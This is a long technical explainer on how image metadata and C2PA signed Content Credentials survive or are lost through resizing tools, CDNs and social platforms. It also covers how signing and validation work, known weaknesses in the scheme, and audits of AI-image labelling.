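Websites often resize pictures with a short program built on an image library. Four common tools behave differently when they write the new file:

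| Tool | Default | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow (Python) | drops EXIF | pass the EXIF data to the save command |
| sharp (JavaScript) | drops all metadata | add `keepExif()` or `keepMetadata()` |
| ImageSharp (.NET) | keeps metadata | set `SkipMetadata` to true |
| ImageMagick (command line) | keeps metadata | add `-strip` |

*Why is Pillow rotating my image when I save it?*, a post by the programmer alexwlchan, describes opening a portrait photo in Pillow 10.1, saving it without edits, and getting a sideways picture. Pillow had dropped the EXIF block, including the orientation tag. The post suggests either rotating the pixels before saving or copying the EXIF data into the new file. Both fix the orientation, but only copying the EXIF data keeps the geotag.

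By default, sharp removes all metadata, including the orientation tag, according to its documentation. Its `keepMetadata()` option keeps EXIF, XMP and IPTC data and the colour profile. That list does not include manifests, so developers who choose to keep "all metadata" should not expect a signed tag to survive.

Unlike the similarly named sharp, ImageSharp keeps metadata by default. Its maker, Six Labors, says that stripping all metadata suits privacy-sensitive exports but not archives or print work, where colour, rights and caption data matter.

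Simplified Guide, a site of technical instructions, recommends putting ImageMagick's `-auto-orient` option before `-strip`, so that the program rotates the pixels before it deletes the orientation tag. The `-thumbnail` option also removes metadata, even when the image stays the same size, but `-resize` keeps the EXIF data.

### Publishing through WordPress

A publishing system such as WordPress stores the uploaded file and makes several smaller copies for different screens. The metadata those copies keep depends partly on the server's image software. WordPress' *apply_filters( ‘image_strip_meta’, bool $strip_meta )* documents a switch, on by default, that strips metadata during a resize. The switch affects only servers that use Imagick, which is based on ImageMagick. Servers that use the alternative, GD, always strip metadata profiles, whatever the WordPress settings.

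Even with stripping on, Imagick keeps some metadata. In 2016 the developer joemcgill wrote a patch that protected colour profiles and IPTC data and let site owners change the list of protected types. The released code also protects EXIF and XMP. A site that uses Imagick may therefore publish a photo's coordinates in every thumbnail, while a site with the same theme and plugins that uses GD publishes none. The quickest check is to download one thumbnail and read it with ExifTool.

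Developers first asked for stripping to save space. In a 2014 ticket on WordPress's bug tracker, a user complained that each thumbnail carried about 30 kilobytes of metadata, or 450 kilobytes for a gallery of 15 pictures. Turning stripping off also creates a privacy risk because, according to a later ticket there, every resized copy keeps any private metadata. In *C2PA metadata testing*, the developer ironprogrammer published a one-line addition that turns stripping off for people testing signed tags, but a resized picture still needs a new signature.

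The originally uploaded file can also expose metadata. *Strip image metadata on upload*, a guide from WordPress VIP, a hosting service for large publishers, explains that the service does not strip uploaded files by default. Site owners can add `strip=info` or `strip=all` to an image's address to remove metadata on delivery, but anyone who requests the image without that addition may still get its location coordinates. The guide therefore includes code that replaces the stored original with a stripped version. This protects the photographer's location but also erases the site's own record of it.

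### The delivery network

Most large sites serve pictures through a content delivery network (CDN), whose servers keep copies close to readers. Many CDNs also resize and convert pictures on request, which can strip metadata that the publisher kept.

Cloudflare has a `metadata` setting with three values. According to Cloudflare's *Features*, the default, `copyright`, keeps only the EXIF copyright tag. `keep` preserves most EXIF data, including the GPS position, and `none` removes everything. With all three, Cloudflare first applies the EXIF rotation to the pixels, so photos stay upright.

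These values affect only JPEGs, because Cloudflare discards all metadata when it delivers a picture as WebP or PNG. Many sites let Cloudflare choose the most efficient format each reader's browser supports, so two people who open the same page can receive different files, one a JPEG with a copyright notice and the other a WebP with no metadata. Testing a site therefore requires more than one browser.

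None of the three values is guaranteed to keep XMP, where the Digital Source Type is stored. For signed labels, Cloudflare's *Preserve Content Credentials* describes a setting that site owners can turn on for each domain. When it is on, Cloudflare keeps the existing manifests, adds a record of its own changes and signs it. Otherwise, Cloudflare always discards the manifests. An AI image on a site that uses this setting could lose its unsigned label and keep its signed one, even though signatures are fragile.

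The switch can also keep metadata the publisher meant to remove. According to Cloudflare's documentation, with `metadata=copyright`, all Content Credentials stay in the file while other metadata is removed. A manifest may contain its own copy of the GPS position, so a publisher who relies on the default setting to remove locations could still publish one.

Cloudflare's feature for preserving credentials works only for customers who turn it on, and it covers images that Cloudflare fetches from elsewhere. The company's announcement made a broader claim, calling the loss of credentials in delivery networks "a solved problem" for its customers.

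A customer of Cloudinary, which hosts and resizes images, asked why an option for keeping IPTC data had no effect. In *Transform Image and keep metadata*, support staff replied that the most likely cause was automatic quality, because the tools behind that feature may change metadata unpredictably and Cloudinary clears it. They suggested another option, which keeps only the credit and copyright fields.

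### When metadata survives but changes

Missing metadata is easy to notice. Altered metadata looks normal, and several ordinary steps produce it.

The small preview inside the EXIF block can still show the uncropped picture after a crop, as it did in the television presenter's photographs in 2003. Deleting or rebuilding the preview prevents this when a picture is cropped for privacy.

Automated checks can miss orientation errors. After alexwlchan's photo turned sideways, the programmer wrote a test that compared its width and height before and after saving. The test missed the bug because both files were 4032 × 3024 pixels. The original stored its pixels in landscape, and viewers rotated them only because of an orientation tag, which the saved file lacked. A program can also leave the old width and height in EXIF's own fields after resizing an image.

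A tool meant only to delete metadata can also write new values. *Recommended "safe" option to strip metatdata?* (TomD, 2024) compares an ExifTool command with an ImageMagick one. Both removed nearly everything except the colour data. The ImageMagick copy kept the original resolution of 300 in each direction, but the ExifTool copy had different numbers.

EXIF has one date for when the camera took the picture and another for when a program last changed the file. An editor usually updates the second date and replaces the phone's software name with its own. A viewing program that shows only one date may therefore show the day of the edit. This is usually harmless, but it can mislead someone trying to work out when an event took place.

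Coordinates are just as easy to change. The iPhone's Photos app has an "Adjust Location" command, which the help site Ask Dave Taylor demonstrates by setting a photo's location to the Eiffel Tower. The same menu offers "No Location". A script can change the coordinates with one command. The manual for sharp includes an example that ignores the photo's own EXIF data and writes a new copyright notice and the coordinates of the National Gallery in London.

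An app can also create a false location by accident. Sample code from Android Developers sets the latitude and longitude to zero when a photo has no readable position. An app that saved those coordinates would place the photo in the Atlantic Ocean off West Africa.

Plain EXIF does not reveal any of these changes. Each tag holds only its current value, so a block with an edited latitude is as well-formed as the one the camera wrote. A file with no geotag looks the same whether the camera never recorded a position or someone deleted it.

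An investigator can look for contradictions, such as a preview that does not match the picture or a date in XMP that differs from the one in EXIF. But software also produces such contradictions when nobody intends to deceive, and a careful forger can remove them. Photoshop can record an editing history in XMP, and IPTC has fields for tracking edits, but anyone can change or delete those records. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, answered "Not by itself" when asked in Sourcefabric's *Why Photo Metadata Matters* whether embedded metadata can protect against falsified images.

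### How much metadata reaches news readers

IPTC's monthly crawl of news sites is the best current measure of which metadata remains in published images. For each publisher, the crawler downloads one lead photograph from each of up to 20 of the most recent articles from the past 30 days. It uses ExifTool to check each file for IPTC fields, EXIF data and manifests. It skips other pictures because they are often advertisements or site decoration.

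IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports a crawl on 1 November 2026 of 7,350 images from 477 publishers in 122 countries. It found IPTC data in 9.9% of the images and a C2PA manifest in 0.54%, or about 40. For 377 of the publishers, it found no IPTC data on any image. In June, 11.2% of images had IPTC data, though that run covered fewer publishers.

The average combines outlets with very different results. All 20 images from the German newspaper *taz* had IPTC data, as did 13 of 15 from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, 9 of 10 from the US broadcaster NPR and 17 of 20 from *The Japan Times*.

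IPTC's crawl checks only the published copy of each image, so it can show whether metadata is present but not whether any was lost along the way. IPTC's *Per-field breakdown*, based on the July run, still concludes that publishers and delivery networks discard data that photographers and agencies "almost certainly embedded upstream". That is plausible for agency pictures, but the crawl can't confirm it.

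Delivery networks seem to explain only part of the gap. IPTC's *CDN analysis* sorts the images by the network that served them:

| Network | Images | With any IPTC data |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 2,545 | 7.4% |
| None detected | 1,772 | 12.8% |
| Akamai | 1,222 | 11.9% |
| CloudFront | 1,013 | 12.5% |
| Fastly | 749 | 4.8% |
| Bunny | 32 | 0.0% |

Cloudflare's low figure is consistent with its default setting, but publishers that choose Cloudflare may also differ in other ways. Even where IPTC detected no network, 87% of the images had no IPTC data.

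Changes at individual publishers are better evidence that settings matter. In 2019 IMATAG found credits on none of *USA Today*'s images and 31% of the *Washington Post*'s. In 2026 IPTC found them on 95% of *USA Today*'s images and none of the *Washington Post*'s. *IPTC Photo Metadata Crawler* (Quinn, 2019) describes IPTC's first crawler, which checked 200 news feeds and found little or no metadata in 20 of 35 countries. Its low figures are a weak baseline because it skipped small images and read only feeds.

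Signed tags are still so rare that a few files can change the results. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that the July run found 15 manifests among 6,845 images. Thirteen were valid, one no longer matched its image because the bytes had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website.

The crawler cannot count manifests that a pipeline has deleted, so the sample consists mostly of files that publishers served untouched. The 13 valid manifests therefore do not show that signed tags usually survive publication. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, more than any other signer, while the unsigned Digital Source Type appeared on only one image in the same run.

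## How to attach a signed tag to an AI image and keep it valid

An image generator, camera or editor attaches a signed tag by writing statements about the picture, hashing the file, listing the statements in a claim, signing the claim and storing the result in the file. The tag stays valid until someone changes a byte that the hash covers, and the picture then needs a new signature.

The signing rules come from version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, published in January 2026. Version 2.4 followed in April and still seems to be the latest, since *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark from October, relies on it.

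### Writing the statements

Every new manifest needs a list of actions that includes either "created", for a new image, or "opened", for an existing one. For an image made from a text prompt, C2PA tells generators to record "created" with the Digital Source Type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia".

When an editing program uses AI on part of an existing photograph, it records "opened" and then the edit, with a related source type for composites that contain AI-made material. Software that reads the manifest can therefore tell a fully generated picture from a photograph in which AI changed only part of it.

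A manifest can also list the things that went into a picture, which C2PA calls ingredients. For a generated image, these can include the prompt, a starting image and details of the model. Prompts sometimes contain private information, and a generator that records prompts by default publishes them with every image.

The claim sorts the assertions into two lists, "created" for the signer's own statements and "gathered" for those that came from somewhere else, such as a caption that a user typed. A validator checks both lists for tampering, but C2PA attributes only the "created" list to the signer, so a signer who vouches for the AI label puts it there.

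Any EXIF or IPTC data should go into the file before signing. The hash normally covers those blocks, so a program that adds a credit line to a signed file invalidates the tag.

### Hashing a file that contains its own hash

The hard binding, the hash that ties the manifest to the picture, has to sit inside the file it describes. In a JPEG the manifest also comes before the compressed pixels, so its length affects the position of every byte after it, and nobody knows that length until the signature is complete. C2PA solves this by reserving space and filling it in later:

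1. The program writes a hard binding with zeros where the position and length of the exclusion range will go, plus at least 16 spare bytes.
2. It builds the rest of the manifest with a temporary claim and an empty signature, and reserves about 25 kilobytes for the real signature.
3. It puts the manifest into the file, which fixes the position of every byte.
4. It fills in the exclusion range, hashes everything outside that range and writes the result into the hard binding without changing the binding's size.
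5. It completes the claim, signs it, writes the signature into the reserved space and trims the padding so that the total length stays the same.

If the signature doesn't fit, the program starts again with more space.

The signer lists the parts of the file that the hash leaves out, and the hash covers everything else. C2PA chose this method after finding attacks on the opposite one, in which the signer lists the parts to hash. With that method, an attacker could add content in an unlisted place and change the picture without changing the hash.

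Bytes inside an exclusion range are unprotected, and C2PA describes how to keep an attacker from misusing them in a JPEG. The signer hashes the first four bytes of the APP11 segment, which give its type and length, so an attacker can't shorten the segment or change its type.

Hashing by byte position works for any format, but for JPEG and PNG, C2PA strongly recommends a general box hash, which identifies the parts of the file by name. HEIC files have their own similar method.

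### The claim, the signature and the time-stamp

The claim lists each assertion with its hash, and the signature covers the claim. If someone changes an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they also update the hash in the claim, the signature no longer validates.

The signer needs a private key and a certificate that links the key to a name. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, the same type that secure websites use. The signer puts its own certificate in the manifest, along with those of any intermediate authorities. The validator has its own list of the authorities at the top of this chain.

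The signer should then ask a time-stamping authority, an outside service, to certify when the signature existed. C2PA recommends this but doesn't require it. Without a time-stamp, the manifest stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires. A time-stamped manifest can remain valid after that because the validator checks whether the certificate was valid on the stamped date.

A picture from a pilot programme at the Arizona Secretary of State's office passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of C2PA led from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, reports this case and attributes such failures partly to expired certificates.

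They also found that an attacker can replace a time-stamp without detection. The signature doesn't cover the time-stamp, because the authority stamps the finished signature. Anyone can remove the stamp and obtain a new one, and the tested validators then displayed the new date. An honest authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement should only make a tag look newer than it is. The researchers suggest including time-stamped statements in the signed assertions as further evidence of the date.

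### What a validator checks

C2PA doesn't prescribe an order for all the checks, but some depend on others. This is the order in which the specification describes most of them:

1. The validator finds the manifests, looking first inside the file and then at any address that the XMP data or the web server provides.
2. It reads the claim. The active manifest must have exactly one, with an identifier, the name of the software that made it, a list of assertions and a pointer to the signature.
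3. It identifies the signer by following the chain of certificates up to an authority on one of its trust lists.
4. It checks the signature against the claim.
5. It checks the dates. The signer's certificate must have been valid at the stamped time or, if there is no time-stamp, must be valid now. The validator may also ask whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, though C2PA makes the online check optional.
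6. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the claim. A new manifest must have exactly one hard binding, and an assertion that the claim doesn't list causes a failure.
7. It checks the ingredients, including any earlier manifests, against the hashes that the editor recorded.
8. It hashes the picture file outside the exclusion range and compares the result with the hard binding.

A manifest that has the right structure is "well-formed". If the signature and dates also pass, it is "valid", and if the signer is on a trust list as well, it is "trusted". Someone who makes their own certificate can therefore produce an intact manifest that validators report as coming from an untrusted signer. When a check fails, C2PA says software should not display the manifest's contents, or must at least warn against attributing them to the signer.

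A file must have only one set of manifests, called a manifest store. If a program signs an already signed file by adding a second store instead of adding a manifest to the existing one, the validator ignores both.

### One file, five operations

Suppose a generator produces a 1,200,000-byte JPEG. The start marker and EXIF segment take up 2,000 bytes, the XMP segment, which contains an unsigned AI label, takes up 3,000, and the tables and compressed pixels take up the remaining 1,195,000.

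The generator adds the manifest in a 30,000-byte APP11 segment after the XMP, which brings the file to 1,230,000 bytes. The exclusion range starts four bytes into the segment and covers 29,996 bytes, so the hash covers the other 1,200,004 bytes. The example uses byte positions because they are easier to count, but a box hash would give the same five results.

| Operation | New file size | Bytes hashed | Unsigned label | Signed tag |
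|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and rename | 1,230,000 | 1,200,004 | intact | valid |
| Change one EXIF byte | 1,230,000 | 1,200,004 | intact | fails |
| Re-encode, keep EXIF and XMP, drop the manifest | 700,000 | none | intact | missing |
| Re-encode, copy the old manifest too | 730,000 | 700,004 | intact | fails |
| Re-encode and re-sign | 760,000 | 700,004 | intact | valid |

A file's name is not part of its contents, so copying or renaming the file leaves every byte the same and the hash still matches. Sending a picture as a document in WhatsApp, which keeps its metadata, should also work if the app passes the file on unchanged.

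Correcting the last digit of the EXIF date in a signed image makes the file fail validation. The pixels stay the same, and only one of the 1,200,004 bytes that the hash covers changes, but changing a single byte produces a completely different cryptographic hash. The signature and the assertions still pass their checks, but the hash no longer matches the file, so the validator reports a mismatch. The validator cannot tell a corrected date from a replaced face, because a mismatch shows only that something changed.

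If a website recompresses the image and copies the EXIF and XMP blocks but not APP11, which holds the manifest, a validator has nothing to check. The unsigned AI label is still there.

Copying the old manifest into a re-encoded image does not keep the tag valid. The website's developer notices the missing tag and adds code to copy APP11 as well. This would be enough for EXIF, and the old manifest does arrive complete, with a good signature from a trusted signer. But the tag fails because the validator now hashes 700,004 bytes of the new file, most of them changed, and the result doesn't match the hash of the original 1,200,004 bytes.

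The developer's fix has left the image with an invalid tag instead of no tag. C2PA notes that a validator cannot tell in this case whether someone altered the image or attached the wrong manifest. The AI label inside the manifest is still true, but software that follows C2PA's advice will either hide it or show it with a warning.

To **re-encode and re-sign** the image, the website first validates the signed original. It then makes the smaller image and writes a new manifest with an "opened" action, a record of the change and a hash of the new file. The new manifest lists the original as an ingredient with the relationship "parentOf", and the website keeps the old manifest in the store. The two manifests together take up 60,000 bytes, just within the limit for one APP11 segment.

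The new hash matches the new picture. The validator applies the hard-binding check only to the active manifest, so it doesn't compare the old hash with the new picture. It does confirm that the old manifest is the one the website recorded. A viewer can't repeat the check on the original pixels from this file alone and has to trust the website's record that the original passed.

The active manifest now begins with an "opened" action, and the "created" action with "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" is in the older manifest. Software that reads only the active manifest could miss that the image is AI-generated, unless the website repeats the information.

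### What re-signing takes

Re-signing an image takes more work than copying its EXIF data, which needs only a few lines of code, and that work falls to everyone who changes the image.

An editor, publisher or platform needs its own signing key and must keep it secure, because anyone who obtains the key can sign any picture in its owner's name. C2PA recommends protecting keys with hardware security modules or cloud key services. It also warns against giving untrusted people access to a signing system, since an attacker doesn't need to steal the key if the system signs whatever it receives. Golaszewski and colleagues mention that Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image.

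To be trusted by default, the signer also needs a certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list, issued specifically for signing claims. C2PA notes that older validators look for a certificate meant for email or document signing, so one that also covers either purpose works with more validators.

Re-signing also adds processing time. The program has to validate the incoming manifests, hash the new file, sign it and, ideally, contact a time-stamping authority and the certificate's issuer. C2PA says this "is not a lightweight operation" and advises signing only at significant moments, such as creation or export from an editor. That advice suits a photographer who exports one finished picture, but a website that makes six sizes of every upload has to sign all six files for each to have a valid tag.

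The tag also takes up space. In the example, the two manifests account for about 8% of the re-encoded file. A single 30,000-byte manifest would make a 10,000-byte thumbnail four times as large. C2PA allows signers to compress manifests, which helps with JPEG, but compression doesn't work with the hashing method for HEIC. A site could reasonably sign only the full-size picture.

Developers can make and check manifests with free software, but they still have to arrange the keys and certificates themselves. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Release notes* cover an open-source Rust library with a "Builder" for making manifests and a "Reader" for checking them. Google's *Introducing Credentio* describes a C++ library that validates manifests against C2PA's trust list or one the developer supplies.

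According to Google, for example, the Pixel's camera app attaches Content Credentials to every JPEG it takes. When a user edits one of those pictures, with or without AI tools, Google Photos attaches credentials to the edited version. It also adds them to any picture edited with AI, even one that had none before. An unsigned photograph that is cropped without AI gets no tag, which is reasonable because there is no earlier record to continue. Google's description covers existing credentials only in JPEGs.

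Keeping every edit signed is easier for Google, which controls both the camera app and the editor, than for a newspaper that passes a picture through several companies' software. A single tool that cannot sign breaks the sequence. The newspaper can keep a copy of the signed original and sign the finished picture with that original as an ingredient, but it then has to account for the steps in between in its new manifest.

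A publisher might delete the old manifest and sign only its own statement. C2PA advises against this because it replaces the image's whole recorded history, though it accepts that a publisher may want to withhold details of how a picture was taken and edited. Deleting an AI image's manifest also removes the generator's label, so the publisher would have to state again that the image is AI-generated.

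### Update manifests and redaction

C2PA provides the update manifest for changes that affect the record but not the picture. This manifest has no hash of its own and refers to the previous manifest as its parent. It cannot include a new thumbnail, and it can record only four actions: opening, publishing, editing metadata and redacting. If the previous manifest's hash works by byte position, the manifest store must begin at the same place in the file, though it may grow.

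A camera that signs offline can use an update manifest to add a time-stamp later. Developers should follow the specification here, because C2PA's separate guidance document still recommends a "time-stamp manifest", a retired type that software should not write under the current specification.

An update manifest cannot fix the hash mismatch caused by the one-byte EXIF edit in the example. It may record that someone edited the metadata, but it has no hash of its own to replace the old one. The editor has to write a full new manifest, unless the original signer excluded the EXIF data from the hash.

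Redaction means removing an assertion, such as a photographer's location, from an earlier manifest. The earlier signature stays valid because it covers the claim, which holds only a hash of each assertion. The new manifest lists what the editor removed, so the validator skips the missing assertion instead of reporting an error. Viewers can still see what type of information was removed.

Someone who guessed the location could confirm it by hashing the guess and comparing the result with the remaining hash. The original signer can prevent this by adding 16 or 32 random bytes to the assertion before hashing it.

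Nobody may redact the list of actions or the hard binding. The AI label is in the list of actions, so an editor cannot redact it and keep the rest of the history valid. Deleting the whole manifest is still easy, and C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against this.

Redaction also works only inside manifests. If the EXIF block contains the same location and the hash covers that block, deleting the location there invalidates the tag.

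### Keeping the manifest outside the file

C2PA allows a manifest to be stored outside the image file. This is useful when the format, such as BMP, can't hold a manifest, when the image is too small to justify embedding one, or when an archive doesn't want to alter old files. A validator can find the manifest through a link in the image's XMP data, through a header the web server sends with the image, or in a file with the same name and the extension ".c2pa".

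Each of these links can be lost, as EXIF data can. The XMP link disappears when a service strips XMP. The server's header applies to one web address, so a downloaded copy doesn't include it. The neighbouring file stays behind when someone sends only the picture.

Storing the manifest externally saves space, but a resized copy still fails the hash check, just as it would with an embedded manifest, and needs to be re-signed. A watermark or fingerprint can help find the manifest after the image's bytes have changed, but C2PA forbids using either in place of the hard binding.

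### The Pixel 10 Pro's unprotected location

Google's Pixel 10 Pro signs its photographs but puts the GPS data in an exclusion range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photograph from one of these phones, and the tag remained valid. ProofMode Verify, a validator that has passed C2PA's conformance programme, did not detect the change and displayed the false location.

Since version 2.2, published in May 2025, C2PA has allowed signers to exclude ordinary metadata from a byte-position hash. Golaszewski and colleagues say this was done for privacy, so that people can remove a picture's location without breaking the tag. The exclusion also helps the tag survive when a phone or website deletes the location.

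If the hash works by byte position, a program that cuts the coordinates out shifts all the later bytes, and the tag fails anyway. Overwriting the coordinates with zeros avoids this.

However, an exclusion range that lets people delete data also lets them replace it, so the location in a signed Pixel photograph is no more reliable than the one in the *Vice* photograph of John McAfee.

Under C2PA's rules, Google never vouched for that location. A signer is not responsible for GPS data in EXIF, even when the hash covers it, and vouches for a position only by copying it into a signed metadata assertion under "created". C2PA also has a status code for hashes that leave out more than the manifest, but it counts as information, not as a failure. Few people who see a valid tag and a map will know these rules.

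It is less clear whether the design meets C2PA's requirement that changes to excluded data must not affect how the file is interpreted. A false location would break this requirement if "interpreted" covers how people understand the image, since it could make a photograph of a riot appear to come from another city, but not if it covers only how software decodes the JPEG. The specification's example concerns JPEG software, which favours the narrower reading. C2PA also says that signers should include EXIF and XMP in the hash where possible, and Google chose to leave the location out.

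Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to protect the whole file, and they suggest additional signatures to handle the removal of private data. For example, if the location had its own signature, a user could delete both and leave the main tag intact, but a forger who added a new location could not sign it.

With C2PA's existing tools, a partial alternative is possible: a camera could put the location in a signed assertion that an editor can later redact. But redaction requires software with a signing key, whereas any program can overwrite an excluded EXIF field. Google's approach is much simpler for someone who wants to hide a home address before posting a picture.

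The researchers say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 include some of the changes they suggested, but that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. Neither Google nor C2PA seems to have replied publicly to the location finding.

AI images rarely have a GPS position, but the same gap can affect their unsigned label. If a generator excludes XMP from the hash, someone can change the Digital Source Type there and the signed tag will still validate. The file would then have two conflicting labels, and only the one in the manifest would be signed by the generator.

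### Signed label, unsigned label or both

IPTC advises generators to use both the unsigned Digital Source Type and a signed manifest. One reason to use both is that the unsigned label survived all five operations, while the signed tag was valid after only two. This depends on the software copying XMP, and Cloudflare's setting for preserving credentials can produce the opposite result. Platforms also differ in which label they read.

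A small developer can add the unsigned label without a certificate, and it takes up a few dozen bytes. But it is just as easy to forge. A politician's supporters could put an AI label on a genuine, embarrassing photograph in seconds and then cite the label to claim the photograph is fake.

To pass off a real photograph as AI-generated with a signed label, someone would need a known generator's signature. They might get one by uploading the photograph to an AI editor and asking for a trivial change. The manifest should then show that the editor opened an existing picture, but only a viewer who reads past the AI label would notice.

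A signature does little against the more common deception, in which someone presents a generated image as a photograph, because that person can easily delete the label whether or not it is signed. Signing AI images is therefore mainly useful for proving which company's system made a picture and for preventing false labels.

Large generators have the resources to add both an XMP label and a signed tag, and good reason to do so. They should write the XMP label first, include it in the hash and sign last. Any later change to the label then invalidates the tag, so a forger cannot make the two disagree while the tag still passes validation. A website that strips XMP also invalidates the tag, even if it leaves the pixels and the manifest alone. For an AI image, this drawback is probably acceptable, because most sites that strip XMP re-encode the picture anyway.

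## How platforms treat signed tags, and what the law will require

A platform can read a signed tag when someone uploads an image, keep the tag in the file it serves, and show viewers a label based on the tag. These steps are separate, and a company that says it supports Content Credentials may take only one of them.

The difference matters once an image leaves the platform. Suppose someone posts a generated picture on a site that reads the tag, adds an "AI" label to the post and strips the metadata while re-encoding. The label is part of the web page, so anyone who downloads the picture gets a file with neither the label nor the tag. If they post it on another platform, that platform shows it without a label, even if it reads every tag it receives.

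A service that passes files on unchanged keeps the tag without reading it, and its users see nothing unless they download the picture and open it in a validator. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and is one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator, which covers digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A missing label therefore doesn't prove that the platform ignored the tag.

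A tester can check how a platform treats tags by uploading three versions of one picture: one with a signed tag, one with only the unsigned Digital Source Type, and one with no metadata. If the version without metadata gets a label, the platform recognized the picture in some other way, perhaps from an invisible watermark. If only the signed version gets a label, the platform read the signed tag. The tester can then download the signed version and open it in a validator to see whether the tag is still there.

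### One video on eight platforms

The best-known test of this kind is The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). In October 2025, reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials, which named Sora and included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They then posted the clip to eight major social platforms with the default settings.

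None of the eight platforms kept the tag or gave users another way to see it. Only YouTube told viewers anything, with a notice that read "Altered or synthetic content". The notice did not mention AI, and it appeared in the video's description, which people see only if they click through to it. YouTube probably read the tag before stripping it, though it may have recognized the clip in some other way.

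The test doesn't settle what happens to images, because the platforms had made different promises about them. Meta and Pinterest had said they would use C2PA to label AI images but had not promised the same for video, so they broke no commitment by leaving a clip unlabelled. TikTok and LinkedIn had promised to label AI video. X was no longer a member of C2PA, and Snapchat appeared never to have had ties to it.

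The finding about stripping probably applies to images better than the finding about labels does. Platforms re-encode both kinds of file, and the upload tests showed that most of the large services remove ordinary metadata from photographs.

Some Sora videos had no tag for platforms to read. The version of Sora that OpenAI offered to software developers added neither the visible watermark nor the Content Credentials, according to The Washington Post.

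### Indicator's two audits

Indicator ran a larger test at about the same time. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, platforms that had all promised to label such content. They correctly labelled 169 posts, or about 33%. Pinterest did best on images, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the videos made with its own tool, which it can identify without a tag. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

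In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit on the same five platforms with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC then used the results to work out which kinds of label each platform reads:

| Platform | AI content labelled | Signed tags it recognized | Unsigned Digital Source Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | OpenAI and Google | not read |
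| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI only | read |
| YouTube | about 50% | OpenAI, at least | not read |
| TikTok | about a third | unclear | not read |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | none | read |

The last two columns are inferences from which posts got labels, since the platforms do not publish this information.

Both audits used generators whose makers had promised to mark their output. Many people use tools that add no mark, and anyone who wants to deceive can remove a mark. The share of all AI images that platforms label automatically is therefore probably lower than the audits found.

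### Why the labels went missing

Some of the pictures had no signed tag when they were uploaded. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found that images and videos made on meta.ai did not appear to carry Content Credentials. According to IPTC, Meta used the unsigned Digital Source Type field in the XMP block instead. Instagram recognized some of those images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube recognized none.

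OpenAI and Google both signed their files but followed different versions of the C2PA specification. Pinterest's software found the AI label in OpenAI's simpler manifests but missed it in Google's more complex ones. Programs that read manifests have to keep up with a specification that has changed several times since 2021. EXIF has largely avoided this problem because a GPS latitude has had the same numbered tag for decades, so any program can find it.

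These mismatches may account for the two best scores, which were equal. If a third of the test files came from each company, a platform that recognized everything from two companies and nothing from the third would score 67%. LinkedIn recognized files from OpenAI and Google but not Meta, while Pinterest recognized files from OpenAI and Meta but not Google. A Google image labelled on LinkedIn would therefore have had no label on Pinterest. This is the practical reason for IPTC's advice that generators write both kinds of label.

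Instagram's result is harder to explain. If it reads only the unsigned label, it could not have recognized files from OpenAI or Google. But if the test images were split evenly among the generators, about 35 came from Meta AI, and Instagram labelled only 15 images in total. Something else must have kept it from labelling the rest.

Indicator found that whether a file got a label depended partly on the device that uploaded it. A phone may convert a picture or remove its location data before the app receives it, and the app may shrink the picture on the phone to save mobile data. Any of these changes could leave the platform's servers with a file that has no usable tag, while the same file uploaded from a laptop could keep its tag and get a label.

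Instagram's parent company has also changed how it handles XMP. In IPTC's 2019 test, Facebook deleted all XMP data from the files it served, but Instagram now appears to look for the AI label there. A service can do both by reading the XMP at upload and leaving it out of the new file.

### What has changed since March 2026

TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok also planned stronger spam detection and an in-app guide to recognizing AI content.

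Instagram is making its users more responsible for labeling AI content. From December 2026, it will stop recommending users who fail to label realistic AI images and videos, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*. Instagram already required these labels, but many people ignored the rule. The company says its systems "may not always get this right" and lets creators ask for a review. Hutchinson expects more false positives.

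A label that the uploader adds works even when the file has no tag, so it is useful for pictures from generators that don't add one. Like an automatic label, it stays with the post, so a downloaded copy of the picture doesn't carry it. It also depends on the uploader's honesty, although the threat of losing an audience gives creators a reason to comply.

Evidence about the files themselves is thinner. Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance*, a consultancy's overview, cites a June 2026 test in which only three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically. The others ran into problems such as file-transfer limits and publishing systems that strip metadata. Rubinlake took the result from the website AI Identifiers and doesn't describe the method, so it is weak evidence about any one platform.

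IPTC examines image files as news sites serve them, but those sites mostly publish their own pictures. On these sites, the share of images with a manifest rose from 0.09% in May 2026 to 0.22% at the start of July. No one seems to have published a comparable count for social platforms. Until someone does, the only way to learn whether a platform keeps a signed tag is to upload a signed image and check the copy the platform serves.

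### California's rules for platforms

From January 2027, California will require large platforms to read tags, show what they contain and not knowingly remove them. The rules are part of the state's AI Transparency Act, which began with SB 942, a 2024 law covering companies that make AI generators. In 2025, AB 853 added platforms and camera makers. On 30 September 2026 the governor signed AB 2713, which rewrote the platform rules before they took effect.

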